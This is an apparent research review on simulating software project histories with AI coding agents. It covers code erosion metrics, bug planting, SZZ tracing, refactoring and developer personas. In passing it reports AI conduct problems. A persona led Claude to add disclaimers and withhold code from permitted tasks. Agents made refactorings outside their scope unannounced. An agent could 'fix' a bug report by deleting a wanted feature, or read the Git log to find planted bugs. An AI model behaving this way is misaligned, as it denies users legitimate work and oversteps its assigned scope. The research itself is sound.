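At stage 1, the simplest program checks whether a filename ends in `.py` and runs a text search on the file. This is sensible because the specification mentions no other language.

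Stage 2 adds nine file extensions. It also makes search rules that list no language apply by default to all three languages instead of just Python. The agent can either replace the filename check with a general table of languages or add more conditions next to the existing check.

Text search is not enough for stage 3. A placeholder such as `$X` stands for one element of code and has to match the same text each time it occurs in a pattern, so the program needs to parse each language. It also has to print what each placeholder matched, although stage 1 allowed no extra fields in the output. A thorough agent would rebuild the search around parsed code, but it is quicker to leave the text search alone and add structural search as another branch.

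With the quicker solution, the automatic fixes at stage 4 have to handle several kinds of match. Stage 5 then adds three languages, each of which needs support everywhere the code handles languages separately. Orlanski and colleagues expect language logic hard-coded at stage 1 to force rewrites at stages 2 and 5.

The paper prints part of one solution as it stood after stage 5. Its function `find_matches_in_file` is 117 lines long, with a branch for each kind of rule followed by a loop that checks again for one of those kinds. Nobody would design a function like this from the full specification, but each addition was reasonable when the agent made it.

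### Two measures of what builds up

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. The calculation uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each decision, such as an `if`, adds one. Orlanski and colleagues combine CC with the number of source lines (SLOC) to give each function a "mass":

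```
mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10
          ÷ total mass of all functions
```

The square root makes complexity count for more than length. Suppose the billing system has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format an address | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Apply a discount | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Create an invoice | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

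Only the invoice function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 100, or 0.72. If its CC were 10, it would not count and erosion would be 0. One more branch would bring its CC to 11 and erosion to 0.70. A single function crossing the threshold can therefore change the score sharply in a small program, but it hardly affects the score in a large one.

Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. A line that does both counts once:

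```
verbosity = (flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines) ÷ all lines
```

If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (30 + 40 − 10) ÷ 200, or 0.30.

Neither score shows how hard the code is to work with. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018), and the correlation stayed close to zero when the team varied the formula. This result doesn't support using measured erosion as the debt score in Herbold's model, where technical debt raises the bug rate.

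### What accumulates during a run

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average CC of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0.

The command-line program *forge* is an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote a main function of 38 lines with a CC of 13. The function became more complex at every stage, and by the eighth checkpoint it had 240 lines, a CC of 92 and about 18 times its original mass. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled seven options with two branches each. It repeated the same few lines for every option instead of moving them into a shared function.

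This kind of repetition explains most of the rise in verbosity. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents' line-by-line style hardly changed, but they kept copying existing code.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, found the same habit in established Python libraries. They gave agents 75 tasks of five turns each, with the agents' code carrying over from turn to turn. They counted an existing function as rewritten if the agent didn't call it but called at least 80% of the functions that function relied on. After the first turn, 13.8% of the task sequences contained such a rewrite, and by the fifth turn 50.8% did, although pass rates barely moved. This share can't fall, because a sequence with one rewrite is counted in every later turn. A constant 13.8% chance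 per turn would give about 52% after five turns, so the duplicates seem to build up steadily rather than at an increasing rate.

The agents often knew about the code they duplicated. They read nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier, and the task description listed those functions and encouraged reuse, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Human developers usually duplicate code because they don't know the first version exists, but hiding code from a simulated developer may not be necessary to produce duplicates.

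None of the 15 models in SlopCodeBench completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Most of the code measured for erosion and verbosity was therefore partly broken, and a simulation with a strict acceptance check would have rejected it. The weak correlation between erosion and passing tests suggests that accepted code would erode too, but SlopCodeBench did not run the stages with such a check.

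### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 maintained Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each, 13,667 in total. The levels below are from each repository's latest commit.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
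| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

A step is one checkpoint for the agents and the gap between two sampled commits for the humans. Average erosion varied little with popularity, staying between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group from the least to the most starred projects.

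Individual projects varied much more. The machine-learning library scikit-learn had a verbosity of only 0.094 but an erosion of 0.407. Hugging Face's *transformers* had a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps separate files with similar code for each family of models. A simulated repository can therefore be plausible without matching the human average.

Staged growth does produce accretion, and agents produce more of it, and faster, than human developers do. Verbosity also rose in about two thirds of the human histories, so on that measure at least, agents differ from humans more in how fast it rises than in whether it rises.

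The exact ratios are less certain because the two kinds of history differ in many ways, and nobody has separated the effects of program size and sampling. A new feature can make up a large part of a small program but barely change the average of a framework with two million lines, which makes the agents' growth look fast. Sampling makes it look slower. In a repository with 3,000 commits, neighbouring samples are about 100 commits apart, so a human step may contain far more work than a checkpoint.

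The verbosity patterns also favour the human code. Orlanski and colleagues wrote them to catch waste typical of agents, drawing partly on complaints on social media. A dead module or a half-finished migration would not match the patterns unless it also contained duplicated code. Erosion is a fairer measure in this respect.

The human repositories are all public and still maintained, and may be cleaner than the internal business software that many testers want to imitate. Many also had several contributors, reviewers and occasional clean-ups. In SlopCodeBench, a single agent only adds features, and the specification never asks for refactoring. Nobody had the job of limiting complexity, so Lehman's second law would predict its rise. All the code is in Python, although the problems could be solved in any language.

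Some of the human code may come from AI tools, so Orlanski and colleagues compared commits from before and after January 2024. In the 321 repositories with enough commits in both periods, median verbosity rose by 0.002 and median erosion by 0.014, and 59% of the repositories were more eroded after the cut-off. They consider this consistent with a small effect of AI assistance. Ordinary ageing could explain it just as well, since the human repositories typically gained 0.0053 in erosion per sampled step, and three such steps add up to more than 0.014. Either way, the rise in erosion is about half of what an agent adds in one checkpoint, which is too small to explain the gap between agents and humans.

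### Newer models and an existing application

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, includes several newer models:

| Model | Effort setting | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.467 | 0.240 |
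| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 0.561 | 0.316 |

Verbosity has improved much more than erosion. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra is less verbose than the average human repository but considerably more eroded. Code from such a model differs from typical human code in having little visible waste but too much logic in a few large functions. Erosion is lower at higher reasoning effort for both Astra and Opus 5.5, so changing the effort setting may be another way to vary simulated developers.

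These figures need some caution because the leaderboard does not list the prompt for each run, and the two settings of Astra used different versions of the surrounding software. The leaderboard also describes 205 unique patterns, compared with 137 in the paper, so its verbosity scores may not be fully comparable with the paper's. It gives only averages over all checkpoints, so it is unclear whether newer models degrade more slowly or just start from a better level.

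The starting code may matter as much as the model. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make sixty successive changes to an existing Java pet clinic application. He used two versions, one built with the common Spring framework and one with OfficeFloor, a framework he is affiliated with. Over the last twelve changes, average erosion was only 0.087 in the Spring version and 0.126 in the OfficeFloor version.

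Part of the reason is dilution, since about three fifths of the Spring version's final complexity was already there before the first change. In the one class that handles the changed function, erosion was higher, at 0.204. The language, model and tasks also differed from those in SlopCodeBench, and the scores varied widely between runs, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the existing code.

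Sagenschneider also objects that erosion does not measure where the complexity is. A complicated phone number check counts the same whether it is in a separate function that nobody needs to touch or in one that developers have to edit for every change. A builder should therefore look at which functions are complex as well as at the total score.

A simulated repository could be more realistic if it started as a small, orderly application and new features created messy areas within otherwise stable code. This would fit Neamtiu and colleagues' finding that most changes fall in a small part of a program, and avoid the steep early erosion of projects that agents build from scratch.

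### Changing the level with instructions

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether better instructions reduce the problem. In their baseline prompt, they told the agent only to solve the task and keep track of dependencies. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they also told it to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, unnecessary checks, trivial wrappers and superfluous comments. In a "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan, write a simple solution, and then refactor. In the results below, the pass rate is the share of checkpoints at which the code passed all current and earlier tests.

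| Model | Prompt | Pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
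| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The anti-slop prompt brought GPT-5.5 down to 0.21 on both measures, which is close to the human average for verbosity and well below it for erosion. Two other combinations, GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt and GPT-5.5 with the plan-first prompt, came within about 0.06 of the human average on both. So a builder can choose roughly how messy the code is by changing the model and a paragraph of instructions.

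The drift is harder to change. Even with the improved prompts, quality declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. A project that matches the quality of human code after five features may therefore be much worse after twenty, unless the simulation also includes clean-up work. No problem in SlopCodeBench has more than eight checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the decline would continue at this rate or level off.

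In most cases, cleaner code also came with more failures. GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt. Sagenschneider found a larger trade-off when he gave the agent an explicit formula for structural quality. Erosion in the Spring version fell from 0.087 to 0.008, but the share of late checkpoints that passed every test up to that point fell from 26.7% to 3.3%. The agent implemented each new rule correctly but broke older ones. A builder who asks simulated developers for tidy code should therefore expect the acceptance check to reject more of their changes.

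## Bug-fix cycles and refactoring

Even a strict acceptance check lets some broken behaviour through, because tests only cover what somebody thought to test. A user notices the problem later, and a developer repairs it. In the billing example, after Owen changes the tax rate, Marta hears that old invoices show the new rate.

### What a fix leaves behind

Marta's likely fix is to store the tax rate on each invoice. Older invoices have no stored rate, so she adds a guard clause, a short check that handles a special case before the normal code runs:

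```
def tax_for(invoice):
    # invoices from before the rate change have no stored rate
    if invoice.tax_rate is None:
        return invoice.net * OLD_TAX_RATE
    return invoice.net * invoice.tax_rate
```

She also writes a regression test that exports an old invoice and verifies its tax. Someone reading the code a year later can tell from the check, the comment and the test that something once went wrong here.

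The fix can also cause a second bug. Later that day, Marta adds credit notes. If she builds them as invoices with negative amounts and forgets to set a rate, the guard clause treats every credit note as an old invoice, and some customers get the wrong refund.

Agents' bug fixes also leave less useful traces in the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined fixes that agents had contributed to real projects and found that the fixes often introduced duplicated literals (the same value typed out in several places) and functions that are hard to follow.

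### Planted bugs and bugs that arise

A builder can ask an agent to introduce a bug deliberately, or ask it to add features and see what breaks. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 128 Python repositories, using an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.

BugInstruct prompts an agent to introduce a subtle bug that makes an existing test fail but that nobody could find just by reading the code. FeatAdd, whose prompt doesn't mention bugs, has the agent think of a new feature, implement it with related changes in at least two files, and avoid breaking anything.

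In both methods, a change counts as a bug only if at least one of the repository's existing tests fails after the agent submits its work. If they all pass, the agent has to keep changing the code until one fails. The number of FeatAdd bugs therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary feature breaks something.

Sonwane and colleagues also compared their bugs with two existing collections. SWE-smith uses rules or language models to create bugs, mostly by altering existing code, and R2E-Gym creates them by undoing human commits.

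| | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patch length (tokens) | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Average files changed | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average net lines added | 36.0 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Solved by GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Solved by GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

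FeatAdd patches are long because they contain the whole feature as well as the faulty lines. Slightly more than half of their lines are documentation, an average of 233 per patch, which is more than most human developers would write for one feature. The two stronger models did worst on the FeatAdd bugs, but GPT-4o did worse on the planted bugs.

FeatAdd bugs were also more varied. When a language model sorted all the bugs into ten types, the FeatAdd bugs were spread fairly evenly, much like those in human code, while most BugInstruct bugs involved stale state or data that two parts of a program share by accident. The comparison is unfair to planting, however, because all five examples in the BugInstruct prompt describe bugs of this kind, and a wider range of examples might have produced more varied bugs.

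Some FeatAdd "bugs" are just failures of tests that a developer would normally have updated along with the feature. In Pygments, a library that colours source code, one test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" In Faker, a library that generates fake data, the agent seems to have added a new category of data, which broke a test that listed all the existing categories. The resulting bug report describes the extra category as the problem, so an agent could "fix" it by deleting the new feature.

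The study aimed to produce training data, and the training benefit was modest. Extra training on solutions to FeatAdd bugs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9%, while the same amount of BugInstruct data made no difference. With the same training method, the FeatAdd data slightly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score. None of these results shows whether an experienced developer would find the bugs natural.

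For a simulated history, the better argument for letting bugs arise on their own is that every bug has to enter through a commit. A FeatAdd bug enters with a feature somebody wanted, whereas a planted bug needs a commit that makes the code worse, with either no reason or a false one.

Later work has mostly continued to plant bugs, because planting gives more control. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to create bugs and to repair them. When simply told to insert a bug, the model made superficial one-line edits. The bugs improved when it had to remove whole pieces of code or undo past changes from the Git log. Wei and colleagues deleted the project's history before the repair began, so that the model couldn't look up the answer. A simulated history has to keep its log, so an agent could read the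 log and quickly find a planted bug.

*WitnessGym* (2026) plants bugs from a catalogue of known types in code that a particular test runs, and the agent retries until the test exposes the bug. This suits a tester who needs, say, a missing null check in a certain function. A builder could also steer the simulated history without planting bugs, by scheduling an outside change that conflicts with an earlier shortcut, as the new tax rate does in the billing example.

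### How often agents introduce bugs

Sonwane and colleagues warn that their method will become less effective if models stop breaking tests when they add features. They suggest having a weaker model write the features, which would also work in a simulation.

Agents' work in real projects still needed fixes in 2025. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Within 30 days of merging, 4.5% had received a fix that human annotators or a language-model judge confirmed was repairing that specific change. In the same repositories and period, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports a similar ratio of 1.51 for the rate of later bug fixes.

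Two other studies point the other way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found slightly fewer bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in humans'. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it, and found that agents had written these commits less often than chance would predict.

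Different ways of counting may explain part of the disagreement. The last comparison includes only fixes by humans, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent behind a faulty change also supplied 69.6% of the fixes, so a count of human fixes would miss most of them. Their result seems more reliable because they check each fix individually, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* identifies fixes by words such as "fix" or "crash" in the commit message.

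A rate of 4.5% would not supply enough bug reports for the billing schedule, where three in ten events are reports. However, the rate includes only problems that somebody noticed and fixed within a month. The low pass rates in SlopCodeBench suggest that hidden tests find far more, although its tasks are deliberately hard. A simulation with thorough hidden tests can probably find enough real bugs without planting any.

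### Measuring the delay before a fix

To measure how long a bug went unfixed in a real repository, researchers have to find the commit that introduced it, which nobody marked as buggy at the time.

The usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. It works backwards from the fix:

1. Find commits that fix bugs, by matching them to reports in the project's bug tracker.
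2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Use Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last touched each of those lines.
4. Discard commits made after the bug report, with a few exceptions.
5. Treat the remaining commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

The delay is then the time from the introducing commit to the fix.

In the billing example, SZZ gives the wrong answer. Suppose Marta's fix replaces the line in the PDF export that multiplied the price by the current tax rate. Marta wrote that line on day 6, so SZZ traces the bug to her commit and calculates a delay of about 17 days. But the old invoices only became wrong when Owen changed the rate on day 18, in a line that the fix doesn't touch, so the real delay was about five days.

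If Marta had repaired the export only by inserting a guard clause, SZZ would have found nothing, because it traces the lines that a fix deletes. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo et al., 2026) tested four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial Git histories with known bug-introducing commits. In 14 of these histories, the bug came from missing or deleted code and the fix only added lines. No configuration named any commit for those 14. PyDriller got 161 of the 279 histories right, and a rule that always chose the second commit got 160. Both were right on 97 histories, so each got more than 60 right that the other got wrong.

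Those scores are weak evidence of accuracy on real projects, because Higo and colleagues chose the histories to isolate particular difficulties. SZZ's accuracy in practice is also hard to establish. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) points out that most early checks relied on small samples judged by researchers who had not worked on the projects. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, lists further cases where SZZ fails, such as fixes that share no file with the commit that caused the bug.

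Delays measured with SZZ are therefore rough, and they leave out many guard clauses, which are among the most important traces for a simulation to reproduce. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoid SZZ by starting from the original change and looking forward for a fix. Half of the fixes they found within 30 days came in the first week, for both agents and humans. Their 30-day limit excludes bugs that stay hidden for months, so a simulation should add some much longer delays.

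### Reproducing the delay

A simulation doesn't need SZZ to find the origin of its own bugs, because it can test every version of the code. Higo and colleagues do something similar to check their artificial histories: for 84 of them, they run the code at every commit and compare its output with what they expect. A procedure for a simulated history could look like this:

1. For each feature, have a separate agent write hidden tests of what a user would expect. Keep them outside the repository.
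2. Run all hidden tests after every accepted commit. If one that used to pass now fails, record the commit as the bug's origin. If a new feature fails its own hidden tests, record the commit that added it.
3. Don't tell the developers. Draw a delay and schedule a bug report.
4. When the report is due, check that the behaviour is still wrong. A later change may have repaired it by accident.
5. Have another agent write the report from the symptom alone.
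6. Give the report to a developer, who writes the fix and a regression test.
7. Run the hidden tests again. If the fix breaks something else, let it through and schedule a new report.

A change must still pass the visible tests to be accepted. FeatAdd can't create the delay by itself, because its bugs fail tests that the developer can run, so a normal acceptance check would reject them immediately. Wei and colleagues solve this by removing or weakening the tests that expose a planted bug. In a simulation, it is simpler not to add those tests until somebody reports the bug.

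Step 5 can follow *SWE-Hub* (2026), in which one agent creates a bug whose effects appear far from its cause, and another reports it in the style of a particular kind of user, without revealing the cause. The report Marta reads should mention that an old invoice looks wrong, but not that the export uses the current tax rate.

The second bug in step 7 also has a precedent. Wei and colleagues use the code from failed repairs as the start of a new task. They argue that these layered bugs resemble the way developers introduce errors by accident.

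Giving every fix to a different developer would make misunderstandings more likely, since the new developer doesn't know why the code was written that way. It would also be unrealistic. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human developers fixed 55.7% of their own single-statement bugs and 46% of their own bugs found by automated testing. A builder could assign about half of the fixes to the original developer, and all of them to someone else once that developer has left. Even the original developer starts a new session without the old conversation, and so remembers less than a human would.

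### What agents do when they refactor

Bug fixes add special cases, which refactoring can remove. Refactoring is the main way to limit the buildup of code, but agents don't always refactor the places where it has built up.

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 Java projects. In 26.1% of them, the commit message suggested refactoring and a detection tool confirmed at least one such change. The true share of deliberate refactoring is probably lower, because the keywords used to classify the messages include common words such as "add", "fix" and "change". The other commits contained 36.6% of all refactoring operations, so agents often restructure code while doing something else.

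Much of the agents' refactoring was small. Renaming a variable was the most common operation, at 7.6% of the total, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human refactoring. Only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits were mainly intended to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% in a study of Microsoft developers. Horikawa and colleagues also counted code smells (patterns that suggest a design problem) before and after each commit, and the median change was zero. Splitting up large classes reduced their size and complexity but was less common. Almost 90% of the commits came from one agent, OpenAI Codex, and newer agents may do better.

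This matters for a simulation because duplication grew fastest in SlopCodeBench. An event described only as "clean up the billing code" may produce better variable names but leave three copies of the tax calculation in place. A builder who wants refactoring to reduce accretion should specify the problem in the event. Horikawa and colleagues similarly advise developers to find the trouble spots themselves and let the agent do the restructuring.

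### Whether repeated refactoring leads to one style

If one model cleans up everybody's code, different developers' files may end up looking alike. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 Java files, each 50 to 200 lines long, five times in a row with no memory of earlier rounds. Each file came in three versions: the original, one with meaningless names and comments, and one without comments.

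In the original version, 45% of the lines stayed the same in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. The model did most of its rewriting in the first round and then left most of the code unchanged. All three versions ended with about six methods per file, up from about three, and about 73 lines of code, up from 56. Inline comments fell from 1.3 per file to 0.2. Peitek and colleagues call this a "homogenization effect".

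Their similarity scores are less clear. The original files and the ones without comments were almost identical at first, but their score fell from 0.98 out of 1 to about 0.87 after five rounds. The scores for the other two pairs rose only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.87. The score is a rough measure because it only compares lines that changed and ignores insertions and deletions. Still, the model seems to make the same kinds of changes everywhere without producing the same text.

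Shared habits alone cause trouble for a simulated history, because its developers should be distinguishable by their habits. Inline comments are a particular concern because they often explain a past bug or an odd special case. Marta's note about old invoices could disappear in the first clean-up, leaving the guard clause unexplained. A prompt that emphasised comments increased their total number, but inline comments stayed rare.

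The effect may be weaker in a real repository. The files in the experiment were mostly self-contained algorithms, and the model could rename methods without considering any callers. In a larger project, other code and outside users depend on many of the names. The main experiment also used only one model, though Peitek and colleagues saw the same trends in less formal trials with two smaller ones.

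Refactoring can also be a source of new bugs. When the team ran existing tests on the refactored files, the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round, and the failures were typically edge cases such as empty input. Visible tests often miss such cases, so these bugs would suit the delayed reports described above.

### Keeping some of the irregularity

The simplest remedy is to limit the scope of each refactoring, such as to one class or one named problem. This assumes that most of the irregularity lies between different parts of the code, so the codebase stays irregular after one part is cleaned. It also assumes that the agent stays within the limit. The unannounced refactorings that Horikawa and colleagues report suggest that it often won't, so the acceptance check should reject edits outside the permitted files. Within those files, telling the agent to keep comments that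 explain past problems would help preserve traces of earlier fixes.

Limiting the number of refactoring rounds is less useful, because the first round changes more than half of the lines. A single pass over the whole repository could cause most of the harm.

A refactoring budget limits how much code the clean-ups may touch over the life of the project. The billing schedule has three changes a week, and 10% of them are refactorings, or about 16 a year. If each one covers a random tenth of the files, the share that no clean-up has touched is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, after one year and about 3% after two. If the clean-ups instead return to the files that developers change most, more of the old code survives, and the pattern matches how changes cluster in real projects. The type of refactoring matters as well as the amount, because an agent can use the whole budget on renaming and leave the duplicated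 code alone.

An interrupted migration keeps a codebase irregular by leaving a large refactoring unfinished. Suppose Owen starts storing all amounts of money as whole cents because decimal numbers cause rounding errors. He converts invoices and payments, then has to switch to other scheduled work. Discounts and reminders still use decimals, a small function converts between the two formats, and whoever writes the next feature can copy either style.

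To produce an interrupted migration, the builder can divide the migration into several events, each with a limit on the number of files, and cancel the later ones. The developer agent shouldn't know about the cancellation, or it may leave a note explaining what remains. Every intermediate version has to work, or the acceptance check will reject it. The method also assumes that later developers don't finish the migration unprompted, which a capable agent might do if it sees both styles and has permission to edit the files. None of these studies tested interrupted migrations, so it is unclear how long the two styles would last.

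## Giving simulated developers different habits

Owen's interrupted migration leaves two styles in the billing code because he ran out of time. Real codebases also have several styles because their developers have different habits. If one model plays every developer, the simulation has to create that variety through the personas it gives them.

### Habits that can be measured

Researchers in stylometry, which identifies authors by their style, have measured many programming habits. The measures below draw on the code features listed in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) and the pull request features used in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026). The measure of error handling comes from *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025).

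| Habit | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Naming | Average length of names; share written like `taxRate` rather than `tax_rate` |
| Comments | Comments per line of code |
| Error handling | `try` blocks, checks for missing values and assertions per line of code |
| Preferred libraries | Packages the developer imports |
| Size of changes | Files and lines per commit |
| Testing | Share of changed files that are tests |
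| Working hours | Hour and weekday of each commit |
| Areas owned | Spread of the developer's commits over the project's directories |

Indentation and the placement of brackets also help to identify authors, but not in a project that uses an automatic formatter.

### How distinct human programmers are

In authorship attribution, a classifier learns from code with known authors and predicts the author of code it has not seen. Bisztray and colleagues summarise the main results for human programmers. In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reached 92% accuracy on programs by 1,600 contestants in Google Code Jam, a programming competition. Random guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Abuhamad and colleagues later reached 92.3% with 8,903 programmers, using code from the competition and from GitHub.

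Identifying who wrote a piece of code is easier with competition code, because contestants work alone, without reviewers or a house style. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, mention a method that scored 98% on curated collections but did much worse on realistic ones. GPT-4 scored 65% to 69% on real-world code by more than 500 authors, with one sample from each for reference. Programmers clearly have strong individual styles, but none of these figures comes from a small team sharing one repository, which a simulation has to match.

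### Written personas

The simplest way to give an agent habits is to describe a person in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 short programming tasks. It compared a neutral prompt with detailed biographies of three characters: Maya, a senior engineer who likes structure; Ron, a minimalist who has worked at small startups; and Linnea, a research librarian.

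| Persona | Length of answer, Claude Opus 4.8 | Length of answer, GPT-5.5 | Tests passed, Opus 4.8 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92% | 97% |
| Maya | +16% | −3% | 87% | 96% |
| Ron | −30% | −25% | 90% | 96% |
| Linnea | −20% | −9% | 67% | 95% |

Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so the models may have just followed that sentence. This makes it harder to tell whether they inferred habits from his identity, but it doesn't matter to someone building a simulation, who can include such sentences on purpose. A bigger problem for a simulation is that the lengths cover the whole answer, including any explanation around the code, so part of the difference may be in text that would never reach the repository.

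A persona can also cause unwanted behaviour. When Opus played Linnea, 55 of its 60 answers contained a disclaimer, typically that she was a librarian and not a developer, and 12 contained no code. Her biography contained no instruction to hold back. GPT-5.5 added no disclaimers and always included code when playing her, so a builder has to test each persona on the model that will play it.

Demographic details carry a similar risk. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports evidence that such details about a user can affect how maintainable the generated code is. Those details described the person asking for code rather than the programmer, but it is still safer to give simulated developers working habits and leave out nationality or age.

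### Personas that fade

Salomon and colleagues tested single answers, but a simulated developer may work through a long session. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and asked the models the same test questions at different points in the conversations.

The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, and their measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model without a persona. This happened faster when the user asked for practical help than when the conversation was about the character. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the persona was still in the model's input. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one possible explanation, that the persona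 receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

Coding is practical work, so personas may fade quickly there too, although these conversations were not about programming. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that three models generally stayed close to their default assistant character during coding conversations. Those models had no assigned personas, but the result suggests that coding does little to move a model away from its default.

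Each episode in the loop starts a new session with the full persona, so the persona can fade only within an episode. The builder can keep episodes short and repeat the persona's rules before the agent commits. A script can also check simple habits, such as the length of the commit message, and send the change back if it doesn't follow them.

### Rules and example code

A builder can give the agent style rules or code to imitate instead of describing a person. Bohr compared rules with examples in 160 sessions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small Python program and then revised it for readability, maintainability and error handling. The rules were to write the minimum code that works, without unnecessary checks or docstrings (comments that explain a function or class). The examples were two short functions in that style.

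| System prompt | Tokens in first draft | Tokens after revision | Functions and classes with a docstring, first draft | Functions per file, first draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 2,826 | 99.6% | 3.2 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 2,304 | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| Rules | 1,113 | 1,288 | 37.9% | 2.0 |
| Rules and examples | 759 | 885 | 28.0% | 2.2 |

Bohr concludes that examples shape the first draft but do not restrain later growth, while rules do both. The revision added 268 tokens with examples and 266 with no prompt, compared with 175 with rules and 126 with rules and examples together. The evidence that rules restrain growth depends on measuring growth in tokens, because in percentage terms the code written under rules grew more (16%) than the code written with examples (13%) or no prompt (10%).

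For a simulation, it matters more that the styles remained distinct. After the revision, the code written under rules was still less than half as long as the code written with no prompt. Rules also reduced the number of functions per file, while examples increased it. A persona made of concrete rules can therefore change the length and structure of code as well as its comments and tone.

Although the rules clearly discouraged defensive code, the density of error checks rose from 4.9 to 6.4 per 100 lines because the rest of the program shrank proportionally more than the checks did. A builder should therefore look at counts as well as ratios when testing whether a persona works.

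Bohr's study covers one model, one task and two turns, and the model had no existing code to match. In a repository, the model may imitate the surrounding files more than it follows the persona. One remedy would be to give each developer a few rules and some of their own recent commits, so that Lin's agent has Lin's code to imitate as well as everyone else's.

### Different models and tools

Using different models for different developers makes their code differ in more than wording. Tihanyi and colleagues had 20 models write 50,000 JavaScript programs for the same 250 tasks. A classifier identified the right model 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Attribution still worked after the team removed comments or shortened names.

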